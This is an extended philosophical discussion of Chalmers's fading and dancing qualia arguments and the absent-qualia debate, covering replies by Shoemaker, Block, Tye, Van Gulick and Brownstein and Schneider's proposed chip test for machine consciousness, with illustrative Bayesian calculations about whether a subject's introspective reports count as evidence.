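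The switch also provides an argument against absent qualia. Somewhere between the spectator's vivid experience and Robot's supposed lack of experience, there must be a noticeable step. Surgeons could switch her back and forth across that step, making the shirts she sees alternate between bright red and something paler.

Aides illustrates his objection about partly random brains with a program that makes abstract videos. Two videos generated from the same starting point each look fine, but a third that alternates between their frames might look wrong. Bob might notice the switching in the same way, but he might also notice it if both circuits were made of neurons. He would be noticing a glitch in the signals, which would not be evidence either way about whether silicon changes colours.

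### Holding the old colour against the new

Unlike Joe's mistake, Bob's depends on memory. Before the flip he correctly judges that the apple looks the way red things look to him. After the flip he says the same. The apple now looks blue to him, but Chalmers doesn't count an inverted person as badly wrong about his experience. Bob misses a difference between two experiences, one of which is already over. To notice it, he has to retain some memory of the earlier colour while he sees the later one.

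A man who lost every trace of an experience the moment it ended wouldn't notice a traffic light turning from red to green, and nobody would conclude that his consciousness and cognition had become mysteriously disconnected. Bob's silence seems incredible only because we assume that his short-term memory is working.

When a light turns from red to green, something about the red must carry over for a fraction of a second, or the light would look the same as one that had been green all along. This is true even though it often seems to people that they just *see* the change, without recalling anything. The flip doesn't affect whatever carries over in Bob's processing, so the comparison described earlier comes out as "no change".

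Chalmers thinks the immediacy of the switch makes the failure to notice it much harder to accept. Dennett's coffee tasters had six years for their memories to drift, while Bob has no time. This rules out ordinary forgetting, but the flip could still change what Bob remembers at the same moment as it changes what he sees.

### A change of experience and an experience of change

Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that Chalmers confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. If one person sees a red bus and another person then sees a blue one, the second experience differs from the first, but nobody experiences the difference. Similarly, they argue, the flip changes the experience, but this leaves open whether anyone experiences the change.

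Van Heuveln and colleagues call the system with the neural visual cortex connected CarboBob and the system with the silicon one SiliBob. When the surgeons flip the switch, SiliBob's experience of blue follows CarboBob's experience of red. They say that Chalmers needs SiliBob to experience a change, because only then is it strange that Bob reports nothing, and that he never argues for this. They think he was misled by phrases such as the system's "inner eye", which suggest a little viewer behind the cortex who sees first red and then blue. They don't insist that CarboBob and SiliBob are two people, because they think it is equally reasonable to count people by their material or by their organisation, and assuming either count would beg the question.

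They argue that the answer is no, and their first argument is about memory. On Chalmers's own view, experiences accompany physical states but aren't physical themselves, so Bob's brain can't store the experience of red. To recall it, he has to reactivate some of the machinery he saw it with, and what the recollection is like depends on what that machinery is made of. SiliBob therefore sees a blue apple and remembers a blue apple, so it seems to him that the colour never changed.

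In the second argument, each flip copies Bob's whole brain in the other material and instantly destroys the original. SiliBob could then have come into existence without any CarboBob before him, and his experience would be the same. He doesn't say that he has just become conscious. The third argument is more exact. Any experience of change SiliBob has must correspond to some physical state he is in. But his physical state after the flip is the same as if he had been connected all along, and in that case he would have noticed no change, so he notices none after the flip either.

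Neither of these two arguments has an explicit premise about memory, but the third seems to need one. It shows that SiliBob's experience doesn't depend on whether CarboBob came before him. To conclude that there is "no experience of change", one must also assume that a lifelong SiliBob would find nothing wrong. Suppose that recalling a colour uses an area outside the switched circuit that is still made of neurons. Then even a lifelong SiliBob would see blue and recall red whenever he looked away from the apple and back again, though he would never say so. The whole-brain version avoids this only because it also replaces the parts used for recall. But it replaces ten times as much of the brain as Chalmers does, and he kept the fraction small to avoid doubt about whether Bob is still the same person.

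So the complaint that Chalmers skips a step doesn't depend on what Bob remembers after the switch, but the claim that nobody could supply the missing step largely does.

The complaint seems unfair. Chalmers says that Bob doesn't notice the change, and he states a principle connecting changes in experience with noticing them. He could agree that SiliBob has no experience of change and reply that this is what is so hard to believe. He says something similar in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality* (1999), a reply to critics. One critic, Sydney Shoemaker, had pointed out that Bob's beliefs about his experience would change along with the experience. Chalmers agrees, and adds that if inverted qualia are possible, we should expect such flips to go unnoticed because memories will change too. He thinks this makes inverted qualia less plausible, rather than making unnoticed flips more plausible.

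That reply works only if an unnoticed flip is still hard to believe once we understand why it would happen. We know from ordinary life that attentive people notice large changes when they remember the last second correctly. If van Heuveln and colleagues are right about recall, SiliBob doesn't remember it correctly, so his silence is not very surprising. Chalmers's principle has much more force if recall happens elsewhere in the brain, because Bob would then remember red accurately while experiencing blue and still say nothing.

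### Changes that people miss anyway

Schwitzgebel objected in 2010 that people fail to notice substantial changes in their visual experience even without surgery. He was thinking of change blindness, in which people overlook large changes to a scene. He added that these are changes in experience only if experience is fairly rich. Many cases depend on the person attending to something else, but perhaps not all do. Someone may fail to notice, after a brief interruption, that the stranger they are talking to is now a different person.

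A commenter on his post replied that people in these experiments could have noticed what they missed, whereas Bob could not possibly have done so. Sebastián similarly argues in *What Panpsychists Should Reject* that there is no reason to think a subject will go on missing the changing feature if experimenters tell her to attend to it. Bob is already attending to the colour of the apple and still misses the change.

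This seems right, so change blindness provides only limited support for Schwitzgebel's objection. Chalmers had already considered the idea that inversion might occur only at the unattended edges of vision. He found the idea very unsatisfying, because an experience there would presumably have to flip back to its normal colour whenever the person attended to it.

Schwitzgebel's second point doesn't rely on change blindness. He compared the switch to a brain in a vat, which receives the same signals it would have received from a normal body. Nobody is surprised that such a brain fails to notice the vat. He also gave an early version of his cartoon of introspection, in which an introspecting module near the front of the brain misses any change in the visual cortex that leaves its incoming signals the same. He told the commenter that he saw nothing implausible in changes of experience that nobody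 could access, since the case is set up to conceal a change we would ordinarily detect.

The comparison explains Bob's silence well if introspection detects experience roughly as eyesight detects a tree, through a signal. Chalmers rejects that picture. He holds that a belief about an experience consists partly of the experience itself, so when the apple turns blue for Bob, his belief about its current appearance changes too, without any signal. But even on this view, Bob doesn't believe that the colour has *changed*, because that would require a comparison with the past, which he is no better placed to make than Schwitzgebel's module is.

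A second commenter asked why such undetectable changes, if they can happen, should happen only to people with silicon in their heads.

### Whether it could be happening all the time

Chalmers had asked the same question in 1995. The molecules in a brain constantly move and change without altering what each part does. Evolution presumably keeps these functions steady because survival depends on them, but there is no similar reason for it to keep the brain's other properties steady. If those other properties affect experience, then perhaps everyone's qualia are dancing now. Chalmers sees no principled reason why changing from neurons to silicon should matter when changing from one neural arrangement to another does not. We would normally reply that we would notice if our qualia were dancing, but anyone who accepts Bob's case can't use that reply.

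This is a serious problem for someone who thinks any physical detail of the brain might affect experience, but less so for someone with a definite view about which details matter. Suppose experience requires living neurons. A neuron is still a living neuron after one of its water molecules is swapped for another, but a chip that replaces it is not. The line between neurons and chips may be in the wrong place, but it isn't arbitrary in the way Chalmers suggests.

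We can also have reason to reject a change that we couldn't notice. Chalmers compares constant dancing to the hypothesis that the world came into existence five minutes ago, complete with our memories. Nobody could notice that either, but we reject it because it is needlessly complicated and nothing supports it. An opponent of organisational invariance can reject constant dancing for the same reason. She can say that the simplest laws would give the same kind of brain state the same kind of experience from one moment to the next.

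She can no longer cite the apparent steadiness of her experience as independent evidence that it is steady, because it would seem steady even if it were not. She has to rely instead on general assumptions about how nature works, as she already must when she trusts her memory of this morning.

### Why Chalmers changed his mind

In both the 1995 paper and the 1996 book, Chalmers considered dancing qualia the stronger argument. He wrote in the paper that an opponent might bring herself to accept Joe, but that dancing qualia were "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept". According to Mogensen, Chalmers reverses this ranking in a note in his 2010 book, *The Character of Consciousness*. Sebastián reports that the same note calls the dancing argument "something less than a reductio", and that research on change blindness led Chalmers to concede this.

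The reversal began earlier, in *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*, where Chalmers says that the fading argument is stronger "in some ways". His reason is that Joe is completely out of touch with his experience all the time, which is stranger than Bob being out of touch with his only for the moment when it changes. Sebastián reports that Chalmers later made the same contrast in a conference discussion and added that the massive switching at that moment gives a good explanation of Bob's error, while Joe's huge, continuing error has no such explanation.

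The added explanation is surprisingly close to one that Chalmers had resisted. Shoemaker had suggested that Bob fails to notice the flip because of an "unnatural tampering with cognitive dynamics", and Chalmers replied in 1999 that the change to Bob's brain wasn't especially unnatural. It also isn't clear how the switching could explain the error. By stipulation, Bob's processing continues as if nothing had happened, so the switching can't have distracted or confused him in any ordinary sense. Memory explains the error better, at least if Bob uses the same circuit to see and recall colours, because the flip then replaces the only thing he could have used to detect it.

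Whether the error is momentary or continuing also depends on which kind of flip the surgeons perform. If they turn red into blue and leave the switch alone, Bob is merely inverted from then on. He has a false belief about how the apple looked earlier, but Chalmers doesn't find that surprising in a case of inversion. The error continues if the switch removes a headache. Sebastián imagines a woman called Marta whose pain stops when a different circuit takes over. If the switch stays there, she goes on believing that she has a horrible headache when she has none. She would be just as wrong about how her head feels now whether she remembered the earlier pain perfectly or not at all.

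Schwitzgebel doubts that even continuing errors are so incredible. Some people say that at every moment they experience a wide, detailed scene, along with sounds, smells and the feel of their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. He thinks this is a real disagreement about experience, and that people's experiences don't differ enough for both sides to be right, so at least one side must be radically wrong about its own experience. Checking whether you can feel your shoes may produce the feeling, much as opening a refrigerator turns on the light. If he is right, healthy people can be wrong about their experience for years. But their mistake is about what lies outside their attention, and checking can't correct it because checking changes what they find. Marta's case is different because she is already attending to her head, and there is no pain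 there.

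## Arguments that sameness of function rules the loss out

In Sebastián's example, Marta believes that her head is throbbing when she feels nothing. Chalmers finds such a case very hard to believe, but he agrees that describing it involves no contradiction. Other philosophers disagree, arguing that a state that does everything a pain does must feel like something, whatever the laws of nature are. If they are right, we can rule out the loss without a replacement series or a judgement about what is plausible.

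### How Ruth knows that her tooth hurts

Shoemaker (1975) gave the best-known argument of this kind in *Functionalism and Qualia*. He was replying to Ned Block and Jerry Fodor, who had suggested that an organism might be in the functional state that goes with pain and yet feel nothing.

Ruth's toothache makes her groan, hold her jaw and believe that something is wrong with her tooth. It also makes her believe that she feels a certain way, which Shoemaker calls a qualitative belief. Suppose another state could have all the same causes and effects without any feeling. The philosopher Larry Davis called this state ersatz pain. Someone in ersatz pain would groan, worry about her tooth and be sure that it hurts. Shoemaker doesn't list memories among the effects, but they belong there because the ache also affects what Ruth will believe about it tomorrow.

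Ruth can't tell from her behaviour whether her own pain is ersatz, because ersatz pain would produce the same behaviour. If introspection works by giving her beliefs about her states, she can't tell by introspection either, because ersatz pain would give her the same beliefs. A brain scanner might show that someone else's brain isn't in the state that ours are in when we hurt, but we could conclude from this that their pain is ersatz only if we already knew that our own pains are genuine.

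The argument can be put in four steps:

1. If a state without feeling could do everything that pain does, then the feeling makes no difference to what pain does.
2. Nobody can know about a feature that makes no difference to anything.
3. People do know that their pains feel like something.
4. So a state without feeling can't do everything that pain does.

Shoemaker concludes that ersatz pain is "not even logically possible". He assumes a causal theory of knowledge, on which we can know about something only if it has effects, and denies that he is treating statements nobody can check as meaningless. He adds that a causal theory of reference would mean we couldn't even name a feature that had no effects.

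Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, compares this to the worry that we might be hallucinating. Someone in ersatz pain would insist as firmly as Ruth might that she has the ache itself as evidence, and not just a belief about it. A common reply is that we can have knowledge despite the possibility of error, as long as our beliefs come from a reliable process. Macpherson finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that we know *if* the process is reliable. She thinks she would know she was conscious even if everyone else on Earth were a zombie misled by introspection.

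She herself thinks that introspecting a real experience differs in kind from what happens in a zombie, much as some philosophers think seeing differs in kind from hallucinating. Like Chalmers's appeal to acquaintance, this view is fairly persuasive while Ruth's tooth hurts, but it helps less the next day, when she relies on memory.

### The computer that runs on water

Block (1980), in *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?*, accepts that we know our pains and that knowledge requires a causal connection. He rejects the first step, which infers that qualia have no effects if a state without them could do the same job. A computer that runs on water may have an electrical counterpart that does the same job, but the water still affects how the first computer works. Similarly, some mousetraps have no spring, but a trap built with one needs it to catch mice.

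In the same way, the feeling of Ruth's pain may be crucial to making her groan and believe that she hurts, even if something else could have the same effects in another system. Block thinks Shoemaker pictures qualia as being like the colour of the wires in a sealed computer, which nobody could find out because it does nothing. Someone who believes in absent qualia can instead picture qualia as being like the water.

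Block illustrates the possibility with a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head with a little man inside. Its sense organs are connected to a bank of lights, and a huge table on the wall lists what to do in every state you could be in. The man looks up the current state, shown by a number on a blackboard, together with the input, shown by the pattern of lights. He then replaces the number with the one for the next state and presses the buttons for the listed output. If a headache would make you ask for aspirin, the body asks for it too, although the man may have no headache.

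The number on the blackboard, read with the table, determines everything the body will later say about its headache, so it serves as the system's entire memory record. But the system isn't an isomorph of you in Chalmers's sense, because the blackboard is only one component, whereas a brain has billions whose states can vary separately. Block wants the example to show that someone who finds absent qualia possible needn't think that the feeling of our own pains has no effects. He doesn't expect it to convince anyone that absent qualia are possible.

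He traces the mistake to an ambiguity. "The feeling makes no difference" could mean that Ruth's pain itself could lose its feeling and keep all its effects, in which case her knowledge would be in doubt. Or it could mean only that some other state, without feeling, could have the same effects. The possibility of ersatz pain implies only this weaker claim, which doesn't show that Ruth's feeling has no effects. A functionalist may overlook the difference because, on a functionalist view, any state with the same role is the same state, but that view is what the two sides are arguing about.

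Shoemaker held to his conclusion in his reply, *Absent Qualia Are Impossible*. He stresses that if a state without feeling can be functionally equivalent to pain, functionalism fails as a general philosophy of mind.

The comparison with water also doesn't explain how Ruth could know that her pain is genuine, a question his original argument raises. An engineer can open a computer and see whether there is water in it. Ruth can't make a similar check, since her beliefs would be the same whether her pain was genuine or ersatz. Block could reply that she doesn't need to, just as someone who reads a working clock knows the time even though a stopped clock might have shown the same hour.

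This reply seems good enough for Ruth before any surgery, but it is less reassuring afterwards. If surgeons have replaced half her neurons, the stopped clock is no longer far-fetched, and on Block's picture she can't tell by introspection how much her conviction that the tooth is agony still depends on an ache. It would depend on any ache less and less as the chips took over. So Block's reply defends the claim that people with ordinary brains know what they feel, but it allows that Joe could be as ignorant as Chalmers describes.

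### A fade that stops short of nothing

Even if Shoemaker's argument works, it may rule out only a complete loss. He allows that two people could be functionally alike yet see colours inverted relative to each other. Their beliefs about the particular quality of their experiences would then differ too, so those beliefs can't be defined by their causal roles. This raises an objection to his argument, which relied on ersatz pain causing the same qualitative beliefs as real pain.

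Shoemaker answers that his argument needs only a more general belief, that one is in a state with *some* qualitative character. He thinks we can define this belief functionally even if we can't define beliefs about particular qualities. But Joe's general belief is true, because he sees pink and feels a twinge. The argument would therefore rule out a Robot that felt nothing, but would still allow experience to fade to 1% of its normal vividness, as long as it stopped there.

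Shoemaker could try applying the same argument to intensity. If a twinge could do everything that agony does, nobody could know how much they hurt. But similar reasoning would rule out inverted colours, because nobody could know which colour experience they had if another could do everything that it does. Shoemaker avoids this by letting people's beliefs about particular qualities vary with the qualities themselves, and someone who believes in fading can say the same about intensity.

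He would have to explain why the intensity of an experience is more like its presence than like its hue. He can make some case for pain, since how much a pain hurts seems closely tied to how badly one wants it to stop, and he finds inverted pain much more problematic than inverted colour. It is harder to see how he could make the same case for the vividness of a basketball shirt's colour.

### George's three inversions

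Memory plays a larger part in Shoemaker's discussion of inversion. He thinks the idea of inverted colours makes sense only because a person whose own colours became inverted could notice the change through introspection and memory.

He imagines a man called George and divides the colour spectrum into six equal segments, from A to F. One day George says some things look very different, as if segments A and F had changed places and each had been reversed. Tests support him, because he now easily distinguishes some shades he used to confuse, and confuses others he used to distinguish. Later the same thing happens to B and E, and then to C and D. After the third change, his judgements about which colours are alike match everyone else's again. But he says every colour now looks the way its opposite used to, and the tests along the way support this.

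At the end, George differs from an ordinary person in what he says about the past. The spectator never says such things, and no test along the way detects a change in her. Shoemaker thinks the idea of undetectable inversion within one person is incoherent in much the same way as the idea of absent qualia.

Shoemaker's reason is that he defines qualitative difference partly by what it does. He calls two experiences "co-conscious" if a person is conscious of both at once, and he counts an experience as conscious when the person correctly remembers it. A difference between co-conscious experiences tends to make the person believe that the things she perceived differ. For Shoemaker, this tendency makes it a difference in how things look.

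This counts against the case in which only the spectator's seeing fades. Her accurate memory of bright red is co-conscious with the pink she sees now, yet she has no tendency to believe that anything differs. The loss is hardest to notice if her recollections fade too, but then the earlier experience isn't co-conscious with the present one, and his definition doesn't settle what should follow.

To compare different people's experiences, Shoemaker suggests imagining that they merge into one person who remembers both lives. One could imagine this for Joe and the spectator, but the merged person would need a brain. If the material of a brain affects experience, it would also affect how she recalled each of their shirts.

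### Exchanging pains

In 2006, Michael Tye argued that we can't conceive of a being that is functionally equivalent to a conscious one but has no qualia. He concluded that we can define qualia fully in functional terms. His argument relies on the principle that if two systems are functionally equivalent, and a state of one plays the same role as a state of the other, the systems will still be equivalent after they exchange those states.

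Suppose that Ruth has a functional duplicate, Rita, who has only ersatz pain. One way to reconstruct an argument from Tye's principle is as follows:

1. Ruth and Rita are functionally equivalent, but Ruth's pain has a feeling and Rita's doesn't.
2. They exchange these two states and keep everything else.
3. By the principle, they are still functionally equivalent.
4. But Ruth's tooth no longer hurts, so she stops saying that it does, while Rita carries on complaining.
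5. So they aren't equivalent after all, and the description in the first step was incoherent.

The principle doesn't mention memory, and the reconstruction requires only that Ruth judge that her tooth doesn't hurt now. She could make this judgement even if she had forgotten the whole afternoon. Memory would matter if she had to notice that the ache had gone, because an opponent could then reply that the exchange might have altered her recollection too.

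Robert Van Gulick objected to the principle. A state's role depends on the system around it, so the state may not keep that role when it moves to another system.

The two-part machine from earlier can show this. Suppose that an engineer builds two electrical versions. In the low-voltage version, part A holds 5 volts when it is on, and part B treats anything above 3 volts as on. In the high-voltage version, A holds 12 volts when it is on, and B treats anything above 8 volts as on. Both machines respond to a long press in the same way. Now the engineer presses both inputs and, at the tick when B checks A, exchanges the voltages in the two A parts:

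| Machine | Voltage in A | B needs more than | B at the next tick | Output one tick later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-voltage, before exchange | 5 | 3 | on | on |
| High-voltage, before exchange | 12 | 8 | on | on |
| Low-voltage, after exchange | 12 | 3 | on | on |
| High-voltage, after exchange | 5 | 8 | off | off |

The two states had the same role in their original machines, but after the exchange one machine gives an output and the other doesn't. Similarly, if Ruth falls silent when she receives Rita's state, this may show only that Ruth's brain can't use it. The state could still have had the full functional role of pain in Rita.

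The engineer can repair the machines by adding converters that turn 5 volts into 12 and 12 into 5. Chalmers's surgeons do something similar, and he stipulates that the resulting systems are isomorphs, so his argument doesn't need Tye's principle. But converters would also remove the reason to expect Ruth to fall silent, because the rest of her brain would receive the same signals as before. She would go on saying that her tooth hurt. Ruling out that she says this without feeling pain would take a further premise, that a conscious person can't be so wrong about her pain. Chalmers defends a similar claim, but only as plausible in the actual world.

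In *Vindicating the Absent Qualia Objection*, Conee (2018) thinks that Van Gulick's criticism doesn't refute Tye's argument, but that the argument fails anyway. He also thinks our evidence very strongly supports the possibility of absent qualia. Chalmers could agree if this means logical possibility, since he rules out absent qualia only as a matter of natural law.

### If qualia do work that chips can't

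Block allows that something else could perform the function that feeling performs in us. Brownstein (2025) argues in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia* that without qualia, probably nothing would perform it.

Brownstein imagines replacing the brain region for colour perception with an ordinary computer circuit that has the same inputs and outputs. An experimenter then shows the patient a green object and a red one and asks her to pick out the green one. She can do it, but Brownstein thinks she would have only a subconscious sense of which was green, like a gut feeling. People normally know whether they are acting on something they consciously see or on a hunch, so he concludes that she would behave differently from someone with an ordinary brain. In his view, this contradicts the assumption that nothing in her functioning had changed, so qualia must have effects.

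This argument assumes that the circuit isn't conscious, which is in dispute. It also assumes that the patient would detect the loss and that this would affect her behaviour. But if the circuit sends the rest of her brain the same signals as the region it replaced, she will say that she plainly sees the green, as Zuboff's stipulation about his gadget implies. If she behaves differently, the circuit hasn't reproduced that region's function, and she isn't an isomorph. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen to a subject whose function stayed the same.

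Brownstein also proposes a way for qualia to have effects. In the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation of quantum mechanics, particles have definite positions, and a wave guides them along one of many possible courses. He suggests that qualia help to determine which course they take. This would require changing the Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum outcomes. He thinks the rule needs changing largely because people can talk and write about their qualia, which he thinks would otherwise be inexplicable.

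If he were right, silicon chips that lacked qualia would probably change a person's behaviour. Godfrey-Smith expects a similar change, for much less speculative reasons.

Brownstein gives the example of an island whose people have been zombies from birth. If qualia have no effects, these islanders should still start describing colours and feelings that nobody there has ever experienced. He thinks this is extremely unlikely, because the information would have no source. His claim is that zombies' physical states would need an improbably exact arrangement to make them talk as we do, not that zombies are impossible.

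One could reply that ordinary brain processes might produce such talk, for instance because a brain keeps a simplified record of its own perceptual states. In any case, we can infer little about Robot from the example, because the spectator had years of experience before the surgery and the chips preserve the records it left. Even if talk about qualia must originate in qualia, Robot could have inherited it from her. Brownstein would still have to explain why chips that can preserve those records couldn't also produce the same words about a new game.

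## Whether the subject's reports are evidence

Suppose a doctor asks Joe after the game whether the surgery has dulled anything. Joe thinks it over and says that nothing has changed. Because he shares the spectator's functional organisation, he would say this whether the shirts looked as vivid to him as they do to her or looked pale pink. The doctor has to decide how strongly his answer supports the claim that his experience has not faded.

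### What the doctor learns from Joe's answer

Bayes's rule tells us how much a piece of evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis. The change depends on how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the doctor starts out 50% confident that Joe's experience has faded. (This number and the ones below are illustrative.) Joe is certain to say "nothing has changed" in either case, so her confidence afterwards should be

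(0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

Joe's questioner can't tell from his answers whether his experience is fading, and more answers wouldn't help. Asking him tomorrow what he remembers of the game wouldn't help either, because he would describe it in the same words whether or not his experience had faded.

Now suppose instead that a fade would give Joe a 40% chance of complaining. He would then have a 60% chance of staying silent if his experience had faded, and he would certainly stay silent if it hadn't. If he doesn't complain, the doctor's confidence in a fade should fall to

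(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375

This makes his silence mild evidence that his experience hasn't faded. But if Joe might complain when the spectator wouldn't, the surgery hasn't preserved her functional organisation. So the doctor can learn something from Joe's answer only if Joe might not be an isomorph.

If the subject did complain, the doctor would learn that some chip had failed to do its neuron's work, but not whether a chip that did the work properly would support experience.

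### A forecast that is always right

Chalmers's argument does not fail just because Joe "would say that anyway". The short version of the argument in Schwitzgebel's *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025) could lead readers to think it does, because it makes the patient's failure to notice a change sound like a test result.

The thought experiment already specifies what Joe will say, so Chalmers doesn't need to ask him. Chalmers relies instead on the general record of introspection, which he thinks shows that rational conscious beings can usually judge their own experience correctly. Joe's answer matters to the argument only because it would be false if his experience had faded.

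Someone who knows that her printed almanac gives a full moon for tonight learns nothing by checking it again, because the printed entry would be the same whether or not the moon was full. But if the almanac has been right every month for fifty years, she already had good reason to expect a full moon. Similarly, Joe's answer can't change the doctor's 50% estimate, but the track record of introspection might show that 50% was too high to begin with.

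So the calculation means that Joe's report can't serve as evidence by way of testimony, but an argument can still use the reliability of introspection as a premise. The calculation doesn't settle whether that premise applies to Joe.

### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test that does use such reports as evidence. It is for people considering replacing their brains with durable chips. They might worry that the resulting system would experience nothing but still convince their families that nothing important had changed.

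*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) gives two reasons why Schneider takes this worry seriously. First, the chemical differences between carbon and silicon matter a great deal for life, so they might matter for experience too. Second, she holds that people do many sophisticated things without consciousness, such as working out an object's shape from the light that reaches their eyes, so a chip might do the rest of the brain's work without consciousness too.

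In the chip test, surgeons temporarily suppress the activity of one small part of the patient's brain and let a chip take over. The patient then introspects. If some part of her experience has gone, she reports it and the surgeons stop. If everything seems as vivid as before, they go on to the next part, and the chips pass the test if she reaches the end without noticing any loss. A single failure might only mean that the engineers designed the chip badly, so it would take a long run of failures to suggest that silicon can't support experience.

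Schneider doesn't expect the chips to match neurons at the smallest scale, so her patients needn't be isomorphs in Chalmers's sense, and they may well complain. This makes their silence more informative than Joe's. Suppose that before the test there are three possibilities:

| Possibility | Before the test | After the patient reports no loss |
|---|---|---|
| The chip does its job and experience stays | 0.4 | 0.5 |
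| The chip does its job and experience fades | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The chip does its job badly and the patient complains | 0.2 | 0 |

The patient's silence rules out a bad chip, which raises the probability that her experience is intact from 0.4 to 0.5. But she wanted to find out whether her experience has faded if the chip works, and the probability of that is unchanged. Udell and Schwitzgebel allow that the test could help check whether a chip has the right organisation at a middle scale, which would matter to people who think that consciousness depends on organisation at that scale.

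The patient may be able to learn more from the test than her doctors can. Suppose the chip replaces an area that normally produces thirst. If she still feels thirsty while it is running, her evidence includes the thirst itself as well as her own words. If Chalmers is right that people are directly acquainted with their experiences, feeling the thirst might give her knowledge that she can't pass on to anyone else.

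But suppose the surgeons switch the chip off and ask whether she wants the full replacement. She now has only her memory of the trial to go on. If the chip worked as intended, her memory record is the same whether she felt thirsty or only judged that she did. So any special evidence she had is gone by the time she has to decide.

### The audience problem

Udell and Schwitzgebel's main objection is that the people who need the chip test have no good reason to trust it. They call this its audience problem, as in the title of their earlier article, *This Test for Machine Consciousness Has an Audience Problem* (2019). People who are already confident that silicon can support experience don't need the test. People who doubt it won't believe a patient with an all-silicon brain who says she is fine, so it isn't clear why they should believe the partly silicon patients whose reports make up the test.

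Schneider is willing to trust a patient after a single small replacement, presumably because nearly all of her brain is still biological. But her report may be about the small part that isn't. If the chip has replaced the area for thirst, the rest of her brain gets the same signals that the biological area would have sent when she was thirsty. Her other neurons may all be working normally, and they lead her to say that she is thirsty because of those signals.

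Schneider allows that someone could build "sham" chips that falsely signal to the rest of the brain that experience is present, but she thinks they would be difficult to make and are unlikely. Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that nobody has to intend any deception. Engineers who set out to copy what the brain area does will produce a chip that sends the same signals, and those signals will mislead the patient if silicon can't support thirst.

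This reply seems right, though it doesn't show that silicon can't support thirst. Schneider can also say that she doesn't rely on the chip test alone, since *How to Catch an AI Zombie* (Schneider 2020) includes it in a provisional framework with other tests. Someone with other evidence that the chips support experience could use the chip test to check that they work properly in a particular brain.

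The audience problem arises whether or not introspection can be wrong. Some philosophers think that a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, as in "I'm experiencing *this*", and so can't be wrong. A sceptic about silicon who accepts this view will say that the all-silicon patient isn't introspecting at all, and will wonder whether a patient with 90% silicon is introspecting. Other philosophers think introspection is a process that gathers information about experience and sometimes gets it wrong. A sceptic who accepts this view will say that the all-silicon patient gets it wrong, and will wonder whether the patient with 90% silicon does too.

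In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel makes a similar complaint about Chalmers. Schwitzgebel has argued elsewhere that ordinary introspection is highly unreliable, but he doesn't rely on that here. Chalmers wants to convince people who are undecided whether Robot is conscious, and they wouldn't need an argument if they could take Robot's word for it.

Suppose the series from the spectator to Robot has 100 steps, and that if Robot feels nothing, neither does Entity 60. Someone undecided about whether Robot feels anything should then be as wary of Entity 60's report of seeing "bright red" as of Robot's. But Entity 55 differs only slightly from Entity 60, and its experience may have faded. The undecided person could extend their trust in the spectator's reports forward to Entity 55, or their distrust of Robot's reports back to it. Schwitzgebel sees no clear reason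 to prefer either.

Chalmers can reply that his premise is only about conscious beings. If Entity 55's experience has faded, it is still conscious, while Entity 60 isn't. It is consistent to distrust Robot because it may have no experience at all, yet think that any being with experience can judge that experience correctly. So doubts about Robot don't automatically apply to Joe.

Schneider could use this reply, but the surgery would then add little evidence. Once engineers knew that a chip reproduced everything relevant about an area's function, they could predict that the patient would report no loss. If they also knew that conscious patients judge their experience correctly, they could conclude, without operating on anyone, that her experience would stay intact.

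Schwitzgebel still has a good point despite this reply. Someone undecided about silicon already suspects that it could send the signals that normally accompany seeing red without producing any experience of red. If that suspicion is correct, the silicon in Entity 55 may be doing this, and she should expect Entity 55 to be wrong about what it sees. She therefore has a specific reason to doubt that Chalmers's premise holds for partly silicon subjects, even if it holds for everyone she has met.

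Schwitzgebel goes a little too far in concluding that undecided people should remain unmoved by the argument. He grants that it would be more elegant in some respects if every system in the series were conscious and reported its experience accurately. Chalmers's argument shows what one has to give up by denying this, and someone who hadn't thought about it before has some reason to become more sympathetic to the idea that silicon systems could be conscious. Schwitzgebel answers that his undecided person already suspects nature is inelegant in this respect, but that suspicion can weaken when its consequences become clear.

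Schwitzgebel himself thinks that systems made of other materials can be conscious. In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, he imagines a universe with at least a thousand species that make long-term plans, cooperate and use complex language. If humans were the only conscious species among them, we would be suspiciously special, as if we happened to live at the exact centre of the universe. This argument doesn't rely on what the aliens say about their experience, so it avoids the problem with Joe's introspection. It may not cover Robot, though, because Robot's makers copied a human brain and so guaranteed that it would give human answers.

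### Whether there is something wrong with Joe

Chalmers's premise allows for mistakes by people who are irrational or impaired. According to Mogensen, Block (2023) suggests in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* that Joe is naturally described as having a pathology, since the processes he uses to introspect are completely misfiring. Chalmers had argued that these processes work as well as an ordinary person's because Joe is an isomorph. Block objects that this begs the question by assuming that only a functional difference could make introspection unhealthy, which someone who thinks experience depends on neurons needn't accept.

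In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, you are looking at a red tree fifty feet away, and a device between you and the tree changes the light so that it reaches your eyes exactly as it would from a green tree. You judge that the tree is green. An optician would find nothing wrong with your eyes, so in one sense your vision isn't impaired. But you are getting the colour wrong, and nobody would expect you to get it right.

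If "impaired" means working differently from normal, Joe isn't impaired, and the claim that someone like him would judge his experience correctly is substantial. If it means giving badly wrong answers, Joe is impaired if his experience has faded, but then it is trivial that unimpaired people don't give badly wrong answers. Block is right that Chalmers can't establish that Joe is healthy in every relevant sense just by pointing out that he is an isomorph, but Block can't show that Joe's introspection would go wrong just by calling his condition a pathology.

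Chalmers could therefore drop the word and say that conscious subjects with a normal functional organisation can generally judge their experience correctly. This is the best reply to the charge of begging the question, because the evidence comes from ordinary people and can be accepted without any opinion about silicon. Even Schwitzgebel says, in *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness*, another post from 2025, that introspection can reliably reveal an intense headache or a bright red shape near the centre of vision, which are the kinds of experience Joe would be wrong about.

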